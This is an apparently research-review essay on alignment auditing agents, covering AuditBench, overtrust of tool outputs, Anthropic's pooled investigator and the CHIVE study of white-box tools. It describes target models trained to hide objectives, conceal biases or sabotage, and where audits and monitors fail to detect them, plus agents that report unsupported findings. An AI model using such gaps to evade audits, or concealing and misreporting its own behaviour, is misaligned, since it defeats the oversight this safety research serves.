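| The tool had searched only the first million characters | 120 of 120 (100%) | 9 of 120 (8%) |
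| There were more matches than the tool had fetched | 74 of 120 (62%) | 0 of 120 (0%) |
| A page number was an estimate | 120 of 120 (100%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 120 of 120 (100%) | 113 of 120 (94%) |

For the first three defects, the errors came mainly from the output. The agents couldn't make further calls, and they mostly answered correctly once the text contained the missing fact. In the identifier case, however, users asked for the number of a page scan, but the output contained only a document number. Even when a label marked it as a document number, agents usually presented it as the scan number, and only 7 of 120 answers said that the output had no scan number. Jeffries concluded that better wording isn't enough and that a system should validate identifiers to prevent this mistake.

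A second model that reviews the answers doesn't solve the problem if it reads the same output. Jeffries wrote a false answer for each case and asked three models whether the tool output supported it. For the first three defects, the models accepted the false answer all 90 times with the incomplete wording and rejected it all 90 times with the full wording. For identifiers, the full wording only reduced acceptance from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30.

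Jeffries then took 46 false answers that agents had written and varied the information and the question given to reviewers. With the tool output alone, reviewers accepted 96% of the answers when asked if they were supported and 98% when asked if they were correct. Giving reviewers the missing facts reduced acceptance to 61% under the first question and to zero under the second. A reviewer of an audit would probably also need both information from outside the investigator's tools and a request to judge whether the finding is true.

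These rates don't measure how often such defects occur, because Jeffries chose cases where the output was known to mislead. They also don't separate the effect of stating a limit from the effect of telling the agent what to do about it. The tools searched an archive, and an auditing tool's output usually needs more interpretation than search results do.

AuditBench's tools do have similar limits, though. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and Petri tools all filter their results before the agent sees them, and an agent that overlooks this could mistake a filtered report for a complete one. None of AuditBench's 13 configurations varies how the output describes its limits, so it is not known how much an auditor would benefit from clearer wording.

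### Why spotting a bad output may not be enough

Agents also accept false outputs when they have some means of questioning them. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with web search, a code executor and a second language model as tools. The researchers replaced the tools' correct results with plausible but wrong ones. On average, agents adopted the wrong result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. They often did so on questions they had answered correctly without tools.

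The agents often made extra tool calls when the results were corrupted, and their written reasoning sometimes questioned a result or even stated the correct answer. A sceptical note in an investigator's research log is therefore weak evidence that the agent will discount the output in its final report.

Prompts that told agents to verify results made them less likely to adopt results from any of the three tools, and mostly preserved accuracy when the results were correct. Labels describing a source's reliability helped somewhat with web search. AuditBench could easily test both methods, for example by labelling honesty steering as a tool that often produces false confessions.

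Replacing the investigator with a stronger model may not prevent overtrust. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly from the links between them. The agents adopted its output wholesale, and those using stronger language models did so more completely. Deferring did no less harm to the stronger agents' results, because they gave up better answers that they could have reached themselves. This was a narrow classification task, so it doesn't show that a larger investigator would trust its tools more in an audit.

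Overtrust may also depend on the type of tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that supply evidence made agents severely overconfident, while tools that verify answers kept agents' confidence closer to their accuracy. An activation oracle resembles the first type because it returns a fluent description that the agent can't inspect further. Chatting with the target can serve as the second type, since it lets the agent see whether the target does what the description suggests. An agent that cuts its chatting by two thirds to read these descriptions makes much less use of its main way of checking them.

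### MAIA and later interpretability agents

Researchers had seen similar failures in an earlier interpretability agent, MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), which a team at MIT presented in 2024. To explain what a single neuron in a vision model responds to, MAIA retrieved the images that activated the neuron most strongly, proposed explanations, and generated or edited images to test them. In one example, the retrieved images showed people in formal clothes, so the neuron might have been responding to faces, chins or neckties. When MAIA added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the neuron's response increased.

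MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* reports that MAIA sometimes wrongly confirmed its initial hypothesis or drew premature conclusions from minimal evidence. In one case, a single generated image of an underwater scene activated a neuron more strongly than any of the retrieved images. MAIA based an overly specific description on that image and ran no further tests. Testing a few more images, with and without water, would have been an obvious check.

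MAIA's instructions may have made this worse. It was supposed to update its hypotheses only if new images produced higher activations than earlier experiments. An agent that followed this rule literally would ignore a neuron's weak response where an explanation predicted a strong one, even though that is evidence against the explanation.

MAIA also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion about a neuron because the image editor had failed to make the change it requested. It could have caught some of these errors by checking that the edited image showed the change.

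To limit confirmation bias, the MIT team let MAIA ask a separate instance of the language model, which didn't know the current hypothesis, to describe the images. This protects against an investigator's expectations but offers less protection against misleading evidence, as Jeffries' reviewers later showed, because a new reader is still given the same flawed output.

Later agents study circuits, the groups of components in a model that together perform a task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) built an agent that designs experiments and refines its hypotheses, and compared its explanations with those of human experts on six circuits from published research. The agent appeared competitive with the experts, but the researchers warn that such systems may reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing, and that comparing only the final explanations hides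 how the agent reached them. A correct answer on a well-known circuit is therefore weak evidence that an agent weighed its tool outputs properly.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that agents built on stronger models usually proposed hypotheses grounded in the evidence. The agents had more trouble validating those hypotheses, mainly because their plans for causal tests were incomplete or their code failed. The researchers recommend keeping failed and unfinished experiments visible to human reviewers, so that reviewers don't mistake a plausible explanation for a tested one.

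An agent can also raise a good objection to its own result and then dismiss it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro generated synthetic data, found that no model exceeded 85% accuracy on it, and announced that it had refuted the hypothesis under test. In its log, the agent considered whether the synthetic data might be harder than real data, but dismissed the idea with irrelevant arguments. It already had the evidence it needed to doubt its result, because an earlier version of its data had produced 100% accuracy.

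### Testing the tool as well as the target

Repeating an observation is the simplest check. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated rater to scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted. Only one of the flagged behaviours was reproducible. Some targets trained with KTO continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message, which the team traced to a fault in the training data. The other flagged behaviours appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 further samples. An agent that reported each oddity after seeing it once would have reported many that nobody could reproduce.

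Resampling can expose one-off errors, but not errors that a tool makes every time. A steering vector that induces false confessions will probably induce them again. To detect such errors, an agent needs to run the tool on a model without the planted behaviour, which for AuditBench could be the original Llama 3.3 70B.

For honesty steering, the agent would steer the original model in the same way, ask the same questions, and count the confessions. A small sample would often be enough. If the original model confessed in half of its steered replies, ten independent replies would have about a 99.9% chance of including at least one confession. Distinguishing a 60% confession rate from a 50% rate would take nearly 400 replies from each model, but the agent wouldn't need that precision to see that a confession is weak evidence. For Petri, researchers could run the same scenarios on the original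 model and highlight the conversations where the target behaved differently.

AuditBench's agents probably couldn't have run their tools on a baseline model for comparison. Their instructions mention an optional baseline model, but the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues describe give access only to the target. The agents are also told to run controlled contrasts, which can isolate what triggers a behaviour. But because these contrasts all use the same model, they can't show whether a tool would produce the same output from any model.

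An unmodified copy isn't always available outside an auditing game. An auditor might use an earlier version of the same model, but if that version already has the problem, the comparison will make a real finding look normal. Models that researchers believe to be harmless can serve as another control. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human and an automated auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and two benign ones. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. But two controls are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because auditors who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both of these a quarter of the time.

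## Stopping too soon or settling on the first hypothesis

Running a tool on an unmodified model can expose a false lead, but only if the agent is still considering other explanations when it gets the result. An agent can stop looking for them by ending the run with tokens left, or by using all its tokens on one early idea. The second failure is harder to notice from the length of the research log, because the agent can fill a long log with tests of the same idea.

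The choice of remedy depends on which of these happened, because a longer run won't help an agent that keeps testing the same idea.

### How the stopping rule limits what an experiment can show

AuditBench can't measure how often its agent would have quit, because the token budget is fixed. The agent also has no reason to quit, since it gains nothing from unspent tokens. In a real audit, somebody pays for each check. If a check costs *c*, a correct answer is worth *V*, and the check raises the chance of a correct answer by *d*, the agent should run it when *dV* > *c*. Trusting a tool too much can make an agent too confident in its current answer. It will then underestimate *d* and stop early, even if it applies this rule perfectly.

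AuditBench also accepts up to ten guesses, which makes committing early to one hypothesis look less harmful than it is. Suppose an agent spends nearly all its tokens on the idea that a target flatters users, then fills its remaining guesses with other behaviours that AI safety researchers often worry about. The behaviours Sheshadri and colleagues planted include opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, so the list could easily contain the right answer, and the run would count as a success even though the agent never investigated that behaviour.

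Researchers could estimate this effect by scoring only the agent's top guess. They could also use the research logs to record when the leading hypothesis last changed. Without such measurements, it is hard to say how much early commitment contributes to AuditBench's results. In their blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues say that agents often fail to turn evidence into correct hypotheses, but an agent could fail this way whether it considered one hypothesis or many.

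### Anthropic's investigator

The clearest report of early commitment concerns the investigator agent that Anthropic built in July 2025. The agent audited the model that human teams had audited earlier, whose hidden objective was to please reward models. According to Wyatt Boyer's reading-group notes on *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent had to identify the model's more than 50 biases and find their root cause, a set of synthetic documents in the pretraining data. The biases included always preferring recipes that use chocolate and penalising recommendations to see a doctor.

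The agent could chat with the target, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, including a sparse autoencoder and steering. Each run took three to eight hours. Anthropic reports that the agent solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions and struggled with fixating on early hypotheses.

According to Boyer's notes, the agent found the root cause in 44% of runs under the best conditions, and it seemed to need either semantic search or interpretability tools to succeed. It did far worse when the interpretability tools used data from all three stages of training instead of pretraining data alone. The incriminating documents were in the pretraining data, so excluding the other stages removed many possible false leads, but an auditor who doesn't know where the answer is can't narrow the search that way.

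Sam Marks, one of the researchers on the project, argues in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025) that almost all the work in an audit goes into forming the hypothesis, and that testing it afterwards is relatively easy. The target in this game is an extreme case, because some of its training documents more or less state what is wrong with it, and an auditor who finds one immediately understands most of the problem. An agent that spends hours refining a wrong hypothesis therefore has less time for the harder work of forming the right one.

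Some apparent fixation may have other causes. According to Boyer's notes, agents failed to page through their tool results. If the revealing document is on the third page of a search and the agent reads only the first, it may keep its early hypothesis because it has seen no evidence for a better one. Anthropic also found that agents had trouble keeping track of their progress during long investigations, in ways a human wouldn't. An agent may therefore lose track of a good alternative it listed hours earlier.

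The 13% may also be too high an estimate for new targets. Anthropic developed the agent in the same auditing game that it used for testing, though it took measures to avoid overfitting. Marks points out that researchers who know the answer can accidentally write prompts that nudge an agent towards it. This is a particular problem in auditing, where a small hint can give an agent most of what it needs to find the answer.

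### Pooling ten runs

To address the fixation, Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings. This system solved the game 42% of the time.

As with repeated user samples, the chance that at least one of *k* independent runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is now the success rate of a single run. At *p* = 0.13, this gives 24% for two runs and 43% for four, so four runs would match Anthropic's result if the right answer were always picked whenever one of them found it. But according to Boyer's notes, the outer agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. Ten independent runs would include at least one success 75% of the time. If the outer agent succeeded only when it had a correct report to work from, it used that report successfully in just over half of those cases.

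Correlated errors can't explain the shortfall in the usual way. All the runs had the same target and started from the same state, so they differed only by chance. The 13% already reflects any weakness they shared, so that weakness doesn't make a set of ten reports less likely to include a success than the formula predicts.

However, shared weaknesses can make the correct report harder to identify. Ten reports would contain 1.3 correct answers on average. If four of the incorrect reports gave the same answer, an outer agent that looked for agreement would probably choose that answer.

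The formula provides weak evidence that something like this happened. Ten reports would include exactly one success 37% of the time and two or more 38% of the time. An outer agent that recognised the right answer only when at least two reports gave it would succeed about 38% of the time, close to the 42% Anthropic observed. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the outer agent may also have combined clues from reports that were individually wrong. Still, if the ten reports came from runs with a 13% success rate, poor selection explains the shortfall better than a lack of successful runs does.

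Repeated runs help less than the average success rate suggests when some targets are harder than others, because results on the same target are then correlated. Suppose an agent has a 26% chance of success on half of the targets and no chance on the rest. Its average is 13%, but ten runs per target would include a success on only 48% of targets, compared with 75% if every target had a 13% chance. Boyer's notes suggest that a given agent has almost no chance of identifying some behaviours. A version of the investigator with only conversation tools ran 50 times on each of ten targets and failed to identify two behaviours, hard-coding test cases and deliberately doing poor research. If none of the 50 runs on a target succeeded, the agent's chance on each run was probably below 6%, and might have been zero.

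Early commitment is also a reason to prefer several runs over one long one. If an agent has a 13% chance of starting with the right idea and never abandons its first idea, doubling its token budget leaves its chance of success at 13%, while running it twice raises the chance that at least one run is right to 24%. The advantage would be smaller for real agents because they sometimes abandon their first idea. Each new run also has to spend part of its budget repeating the basic exploration. A fair test would compare Anthropic's ten pooled runs with one run given the same total budget of 30 to 80 hours.

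### An agent that ends its own runs

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, the agent decided for itself when to stop. The researchers gave it circuits that earlier studies had identified and asked it to explain what each component did. Most components were attention heads, which move information between tokens.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and started with logit lens and attention results for ten prompts. In each round it analysed the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose its next experiments. These could include activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another to see how the model's prediction changes. The agent ended the run by writing a final hypothesis without calling any more tools.

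The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. The researchers compared it with a one-shot system, in which the same language model wrote an explanation in a single pass from a fixed set of tool outputs. These outputs included patching results, but for randomly chosen prompts instead of ones designed to test a hypothesis. Across six tasks, the agent's explanations matched those of human experts about as well as the one-shot explanations did.

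This is consistent with the agent stopping before it learned anything new from its experiments, but the scoring could also have hidden an improvement. GPT-5 judged each explanation by matching it to one of the descriptions published for that circuit. Each circuit had only two to seven descriptions, so a rough explanation could often match the right description, and the agent gained nothing by adding detail.

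The experts' descriptions were sometimes questionable too. One study had labelled an attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, and when the researchers checked 150 ordinary text examples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42%. An agent that kept testing this head and reported the exceptions could have scored worse than one that accepted the simple label.

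The researchers also tried a measure that doesn't rely on published answers and so avoids the problem with human labels. They swapped parts of two attention heads' weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If a system had correctly grouped heads with the same function, a swap within one group should have made little difference. On the five tasks where they used this measure, the agent's average score was higher than the one-shot system's on two and lower on three. So this measure also gives no clear sign that the agent's extra rounds helped.

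### Checking whether the agent already knew the answer

Extra experiments would also add little if the language model had memorized the published result. To test for this, the researchers asked Claude to describe the best-known circuit in the set without running any experiments. This circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude listed the circuit's components, including their exact layers and positions, and described what they did.

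The transcripts showed few signs of this. Claude never said during its analysis that it recognised the task, most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, and it didn't reproduce the published findings perfectly. For other circuits, it could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

To find out whether the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers scrambled the tool results. They mixed each original result with a randomly permuted version of it:

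(1 − *α*) × original + *α* × permuted.

The agent saw the real results at *α* = 0 and only scrambled ones at *α* = 1. The agent and the one-shot system did much worse when *α* was above 0.7, so they can't have been working from memory alone. Their performance hardly changed below that level, possibly, the researchers say, because the model filled the gaps from memory or recovered the real pattern despite the noise.

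A reader who compared ten prompts could probably recover the pattern. Suppose the logit lens gives the name "Mary" a probability of 90%, and scrambling moves that 90% to an unrelated word. At *α* = 0.6, the unrelated word gets at least 54% and "Mary" gets at least 36%. The wrong word ranks first, but it will usually be different for each prompt, while the correct name will keep appearing just below it.

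The noise test therefore shows that the agent used its evidence, but not that it needed 4.5 rounds of it. To measure premature stopping directly, researchers could make the agent continue after it writes a final hypothesis and check how often its new answer is better. They would need unpublished circuits, because a model that has memorized the answer can stop early without losing accuracy.

### Explanations that fit most cases

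Agents also need to keep testing because an explanation can be right in general and still miss an important exception. This was already a problem in 2023, when Schwettmann and colleagues introduced FIND, a benchmark of functions that resemble components of neural networks. Language-model agents could choose inputs, observe the outputs and revise their descriptions, but the descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour and miss local details.

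Suppose a function doubles every number from 0 to 100 except those between 40 and 45. An agent that tries ten random inputs has a 60% chance of missing the exception, and it would need 59 inputs to have a 95% chance of finding it. After ten inputs, every result may fit "doubles its input", leaving the agent with no reason to continue. An auditor faces the same difficulty when a target model misbehaves only with certain users.

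More recent work on sparse autoencoder features found similar errors. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* examined 50 feature descriptions from Delphi, which shows a language model text that activates a feature and asks it to describe the pattern. The researchers judged that 38% of the descriptions failed, some because they were too broad or too narrow. They then built an agent that could test its hypotheses, steer the model and refine its descriptions, but it only matched Delphi's scores.

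Agents' extra steps may improve their descriptions in ways that Delphi's scoring misses, because the scoring has a similar weakness to the matching in the circuit study. It tests whether a language model can use a description to predict which sentences or tokens activate the feature. A slightly too broad description can score well unless the sentences happen to include the cases where it fails.

### Continuing when the evidence calls for a change

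Research on other kinds of agents suggests that quitting early may be less of a problem than failing to change course. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on 97 data-analysis tasks, mostly based on industrial quality control. The agent has to check that certain conditions hold before it continues. For example, it shouldn't analyse measurements from a gauge that is too unreliable.

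The benchmark includes pairs of tasks that pose the same decision with different data, so that continuing is right in one and wrong in the other. The models made the right choice 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they shouldn't have. Even when a model had correctly computed and reported a result that ruled out the planned analysis, it took the wrong route in 201 of 272 decisions (74%).

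Some of these errors were less serious than they sound, because running a forbidden analysis counted as an error even if the agent didn't use the result. Experts who reviewed a sample of the final reports estimated that the agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have changed course (interval 31% to 61%).

Eighteen of the tasks required the agent to switch to a different analysis, which is the closest equivalent to abandoning a hypothesis in an audit. Ten of the 13 models handled none of these correctly on their first attempt, and the best model managed four. The models included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are much stronger than the Claude Haiku 4.5 agent in AuditBench, so a more capable investigator wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem.

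These percentages can't serve as estimates for auditing. Peng and colleagues measured failures to stop, so their results are little help in estimating how often an investigator would quit too soon. Their tasks also have explicit rules, such as a maximum acceptable error for a gauge, whereas auditors have no standard rule for when to give up on a hypothesis. Without such a rule, auditing agents could be worse at changing course. But they could also be better at it, because an audit doesn't come with a planned series of analyses that the agent may treat as required. Like the agents in the study, though, an auditing agent could probably record a result that undermines its plan and still carry on with the plan.

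### Possible remedies

AuditBench applies its token budget to every configuration, so its results can't show how much a minimum budget helps. *How good are slop-vestigators?* describes a design that could provide the missing comparison. Its agents investigate a set of logs with a limit of 10 minutes, 30 minutes or 2 hours, and after every tool call they get a message with the time remaining. If researchers varied an auditing agent's budget in the same way and recorded its leading hypothesis throughout, they could see whether extra time changed its answer or only made it more confident.

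Requiring agents to look for contrary evidence addresses early commitment more directly. The agent in the circuit study was already instructed to propose two to five hypotheses whenever it received new results, design experiments that could refine or falsify them, and test them on new prompts. It was also required to run patching experiments. It followed much of this advice, for example by changing the verbs and characters in its test sentences, but did no better than the one-shot system. The researchers didn't run the agent without these instructions, which may have helped somewhat. In the same prompt, the agent was also told to finish once it thought its hypothesis was "proved", which leaves the decision to stop with an agent that may be overconfident.

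Changing the instructions can help some models and cause new errors in others. Peng and colleagues explicitly told their agents that they could stop. One model's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% when it should have changed course, but fell from 82% to 67% when it should have continued. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy rose from 17% to 44% in the first case and did not fall in the second. Twelve of the 13 models still chose wrongly more than half the time when the evidence was against continuing. An auditing prompt that tells agents to abandon weak hypotheses could similarly lead them to abandon correct ones, because the right hypothesis often looks weak at first.

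Anthropic's pooled system has the best evidence behind it, since it roughly tripled the success rate on the same target. It works partly because each investigator starts without knowing what the others believe. A reviewer of a single finished report doesn't have this advantage, because the report contains the evidence its author thought worth collecting. Anthropic's outer agent had ten reports to compare, but it still seems to have missed correct answers that were probably among them. It might do better if it tested each report's main claim on the target, including any claim that appeared only once. If Marks is right that testing a hypothesis is the easy part of an audit, this would add little work to the ten runs.

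## Weaknesses of the tools themselves

Longer audits and pooled runs help only if the tools return useful information. The argument against expecting much from better agents is that even a perfect reader can't extract information that a tool's output doesn't contain.

Suppose a target has one of two behaviours with equal probability, and a tool's output follows the distribution *P* for one and *Q* for the other. A reader who sees only the output can name the right behaviour with a probability of at most

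½ + ½ TV(*P*, *Q*)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set of outputs. If the two distributions are identical, the best possible reader is guessing. A better agent can get closer to this limit, but raising it takes a better tool or a better choice of what to examine with it.

### White-box tools on different kinds of target

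In the revised AuditBench experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that white-box tools helped most on synthetic-document models trained with SFT not to confess. Agents with these tools had an average success rate of 46.9% on those models, compared with 40.2% for the default agent. On transcript-trained models with the same SFT training, the rates were 34.4% and 33.5%. On models given the stronger KTO training, agents with white-box tools did worse than the default agent, by 3.5 percentage points on synthetic-document models and 3.8 on transcript-trained ones.

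These averages cover five tools, including honesty steering, which did badly everywhere. Its overall results imply that it lost an average of about 14 points on the three kinds of target other than synthetic-document models with SFT. If it lost 14 points on each of the three, the other four tools averaged about one point below the default agent on the KTO targets and four or five points above it on transcript-trained models with SFT. On synthetic-document models with SFT, they averaged about 11 points above it. These four tools therefore probably did little harm on the KTO targets, but they didn't help there as they did on the SFT models.

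The same agent could identify many of these behaviours when a tool gave it readable evidence. With scaffolded text completion, it succeeded in 82.6% of runs on synthetic-document models with KTO training, while white-box tools gave it no advantage on average on those models. The targets and the investigator were the same, so the difference came from what the tools returned. The white-box outputs may still have contained the information in a form that Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't interpret.

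Models trained on transcripts and with KTO were hard to audit with any tool. Nine of the 12 tools lowered the agent's success rate below its default, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. An agent that used the tools better might have gained more from them, but these results don't show that the gain would have been large.

### Reading one layer on 50 fixed prompts

The sparse autoencoder and logit lens tools read only layer 50 of the target, and the activation oracle tool reads only layer 40. All three are limited to the same 50 generic prompts, whatever the agent suspects.

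This is a problem for a behaviour like Contextual Optimism, the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. A prompt that doesn't mention the user's employer gives the target no occasion to show it. If training didn't change the target's activations on such prompts, the tools would return the same report with or without the behaviour, and *P* and *Q* would be identical. None of the white-box tools helped agents find Contextual Optimism, although scaffolded user sampling did.

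Running the audit again doesn't help either, because the set of prompts is fixed and a behaviour that none of them brings out stays hidden in all 16 runs. If the prompts were drawn at random, an agent that found nothing could draw another set. For a behaviour that 1% of ordinary prompts bring out, a random set of 50 would include at least one such prompt 39% of the time.

However, a behaviour can leave traces in conversations where it doesn't appear. The planted opposition to AI regulation appears only in discussions of specific legislation, but in the revised experiments, agents with the sparse autoencoder identified it in 8 of 16 runs on one synthetic-document target, compared with 1 for the default agent. Activation oracles did even better. The sparse autoencoder's report included features about AI governance and criticism of governmental systems. Training on 40,000 documents about one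 behaviour may make related concepts active in almost every conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training may make their targets easier to audit than models whose problems emerge more diffusely.

### CHIVE, a test with tools the agent can aim

If fixed prompts were the main problem, tools that let an agent choose which passage to examine should do better. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools on behaviours that nobody had planted.

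They found the behaviours with a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). For the evaluation, it collected 30 replies from a target to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 read the replies and flagged unexpected behaviours that occurred at least 30% of the time. An agent running on the same model then ran 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one, it edited the prompt and collected 30 new replies, and another model counted how many still showed the behaviour. A judge scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation, and the researchers kept investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10.

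In one investigation, the target Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. The model made this error in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else. The original names apparently led the model to treat "max" as the upper limit.

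Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into yes-or-no claims. Let *x* be the original prompt, *x*′ the edited prompt and *Y* the behaviour. Each claim says that the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points:

|P(*Y* | *x*′) − P(*Y* | *x*)| ≥ 0.3

The researchers labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 percentage points and false if it was at most 15. Leaving out the cases in between was sensible, because the difference between two rates measured on 30 replies each can have a standard error of 13 points. The false claims are plausible, since each describes an edit the investigating agent chose to test. After removing claims with vague causes, results that didn't reproduce and edits that changed several things at once, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

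A predictor agent then read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The baseline predictor had no tools, and each of the others could make up to five calls to a single tool. Predictors with the activation oracle chose a stretch of the conversation and asked a question about its activations. Predictors with one of the other two tools chose up to 32 tokens per call. The sparse autoencoder returned the 15 strongest features at each token, and the natural-language autoencoder, a newer tool, returned a written description of the activation at each token.

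None of the tools improved the predictions. The table gives the AUROC for predictors built on three families of models (guessing would score 0.5).

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

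The Gemini predictor did much worse with two of the tools, while the other predictors' performance hardly changed. How an agent handles weak evidence therefore matters a great deal, but in this test the better agents only avoided doing worse and gained nothing from the tools.

The researchers tested whether other settings would change this result, varying the limit on tool calls from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. They also rewrote the prompts by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. Neither attempt produced any uplift. The tools also did not help on a second target, Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, or on the full, unfiltered set of 4,433 Gemma claims.

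For conversations shorter than 800 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictor the natural-language autoencoder's description of every token at once. This removed one possible cause of underuse, because the predictor no longer had to decide where to look, but it still did no better than with the conversation alone.

### What the tool outputs contained

The tools did influence the predictors' answers. Depending on the tool and on whether the edit changed the behaviour, 8% to 16% of their yes-or-no answers differed from the baseline predictor's. Most of these answers changed to predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit did change the behaviour, and rose from 74% to 81% on claims where it didn't. Across both kinds of claim, accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

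In a case from an earlier run, Gemma recommended the model MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The edit added a requirement that the chatbot answer in natural language. Nothing in the tool's descriptions suggested that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor reasoned that the requirement would make no difference. It correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

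In another case, the natural-language autoencoder misled the predictor. The user hadn't named a Twitch channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Its estimate fell from 0.56 to 0.32, although the edit did remove the behaviour. The baseline predictor had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting.

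The outputs usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. A judge model reviewed the descriptions that predictors had requested for 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, and found an explicit statement of the cause for 3 of the claims (0.6%). When it reviewed the descriptions of every token in the conversation, the figure rose only to 1.2%, so choosing better tokens to inspect would have uncovered very few additional causes.

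Weaker clues were more common. A second judge, which didn't know the right answers, found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the claims where the edit mattered and 30% of those where it didn't. A reader who knew only whether a claim had such a clue could therefore reach at most 58.5% accuracy on a balanced set (the total variation distance is 0.17). The predictor could already do better from the conversation. Adding the clue rates to its predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001, which suggests that most of the clues repeated information already in the conversation.

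A description of an activation may be the wrong kind of evidence for this task. Each claim compares the target's behavior on two prompts, but the tools read activations only from the original one. An activation may represent "famous streamers" without encoding what the target would have done if the default setting had been different. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding such causes might require access to a model's weights or circuits. They also leave open the possibility that the activations contain the information but current tools, or current ways of using them, fail to extract it.

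The predictors might also have gained nothing because no further improvement was possible, since some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them. A separate experiment provides some evidence against this. The researchers trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour. On the unfiltered claims, the trained models slightly outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations, by 0.015 and 0.033 AUROC, so Opus had not reached the limit of what could be predicted about those targets. Models trained on another model's claims also predicted its behaviour as well as that model did after the same training. The extra accuracy therefore seems to come from examples of how a target behaves, and there was no sign that a model benefits from access to its own internal states.

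CHIVE excludes one of the main ways an auditor would use these tools. The predictor couldn't edit the prompt or steer the target, because that would have revealed the answer. In a real audit, an agent that read about famous streamers could change the default setting and see what happened. A misleading output would then waste a few messages rather than lead the agent to the wrong answer.

### The natural-language autoencoder in an auditing game

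The best evidence that a white-box tool can help comes from the tool's own developers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found that their natural-language autoencoder helped agents discover a target's hidden objective in an auditing game.

The tool consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training makes the average of

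‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

as small as possible, where AR(*z*) is the reconstructed activation. The finished autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

This training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, even if they contain false statements. The tool often invents details. Its description of a couplet about a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which didn't appear in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of such false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

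Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme of a text were more reliable than those about specific details, and that statements repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. But they could check only statements about the text. Nobody can look up whether a statement about a model's reasoning is correct, so it isn't clear that the same patterns hold for those statements.

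The target in the auditing game was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden objective that human teams and Anthropic's earlier agent had investigated. Its pretraining data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models. Later training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. The auditing agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the original game. The agent could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use the natural-language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data.

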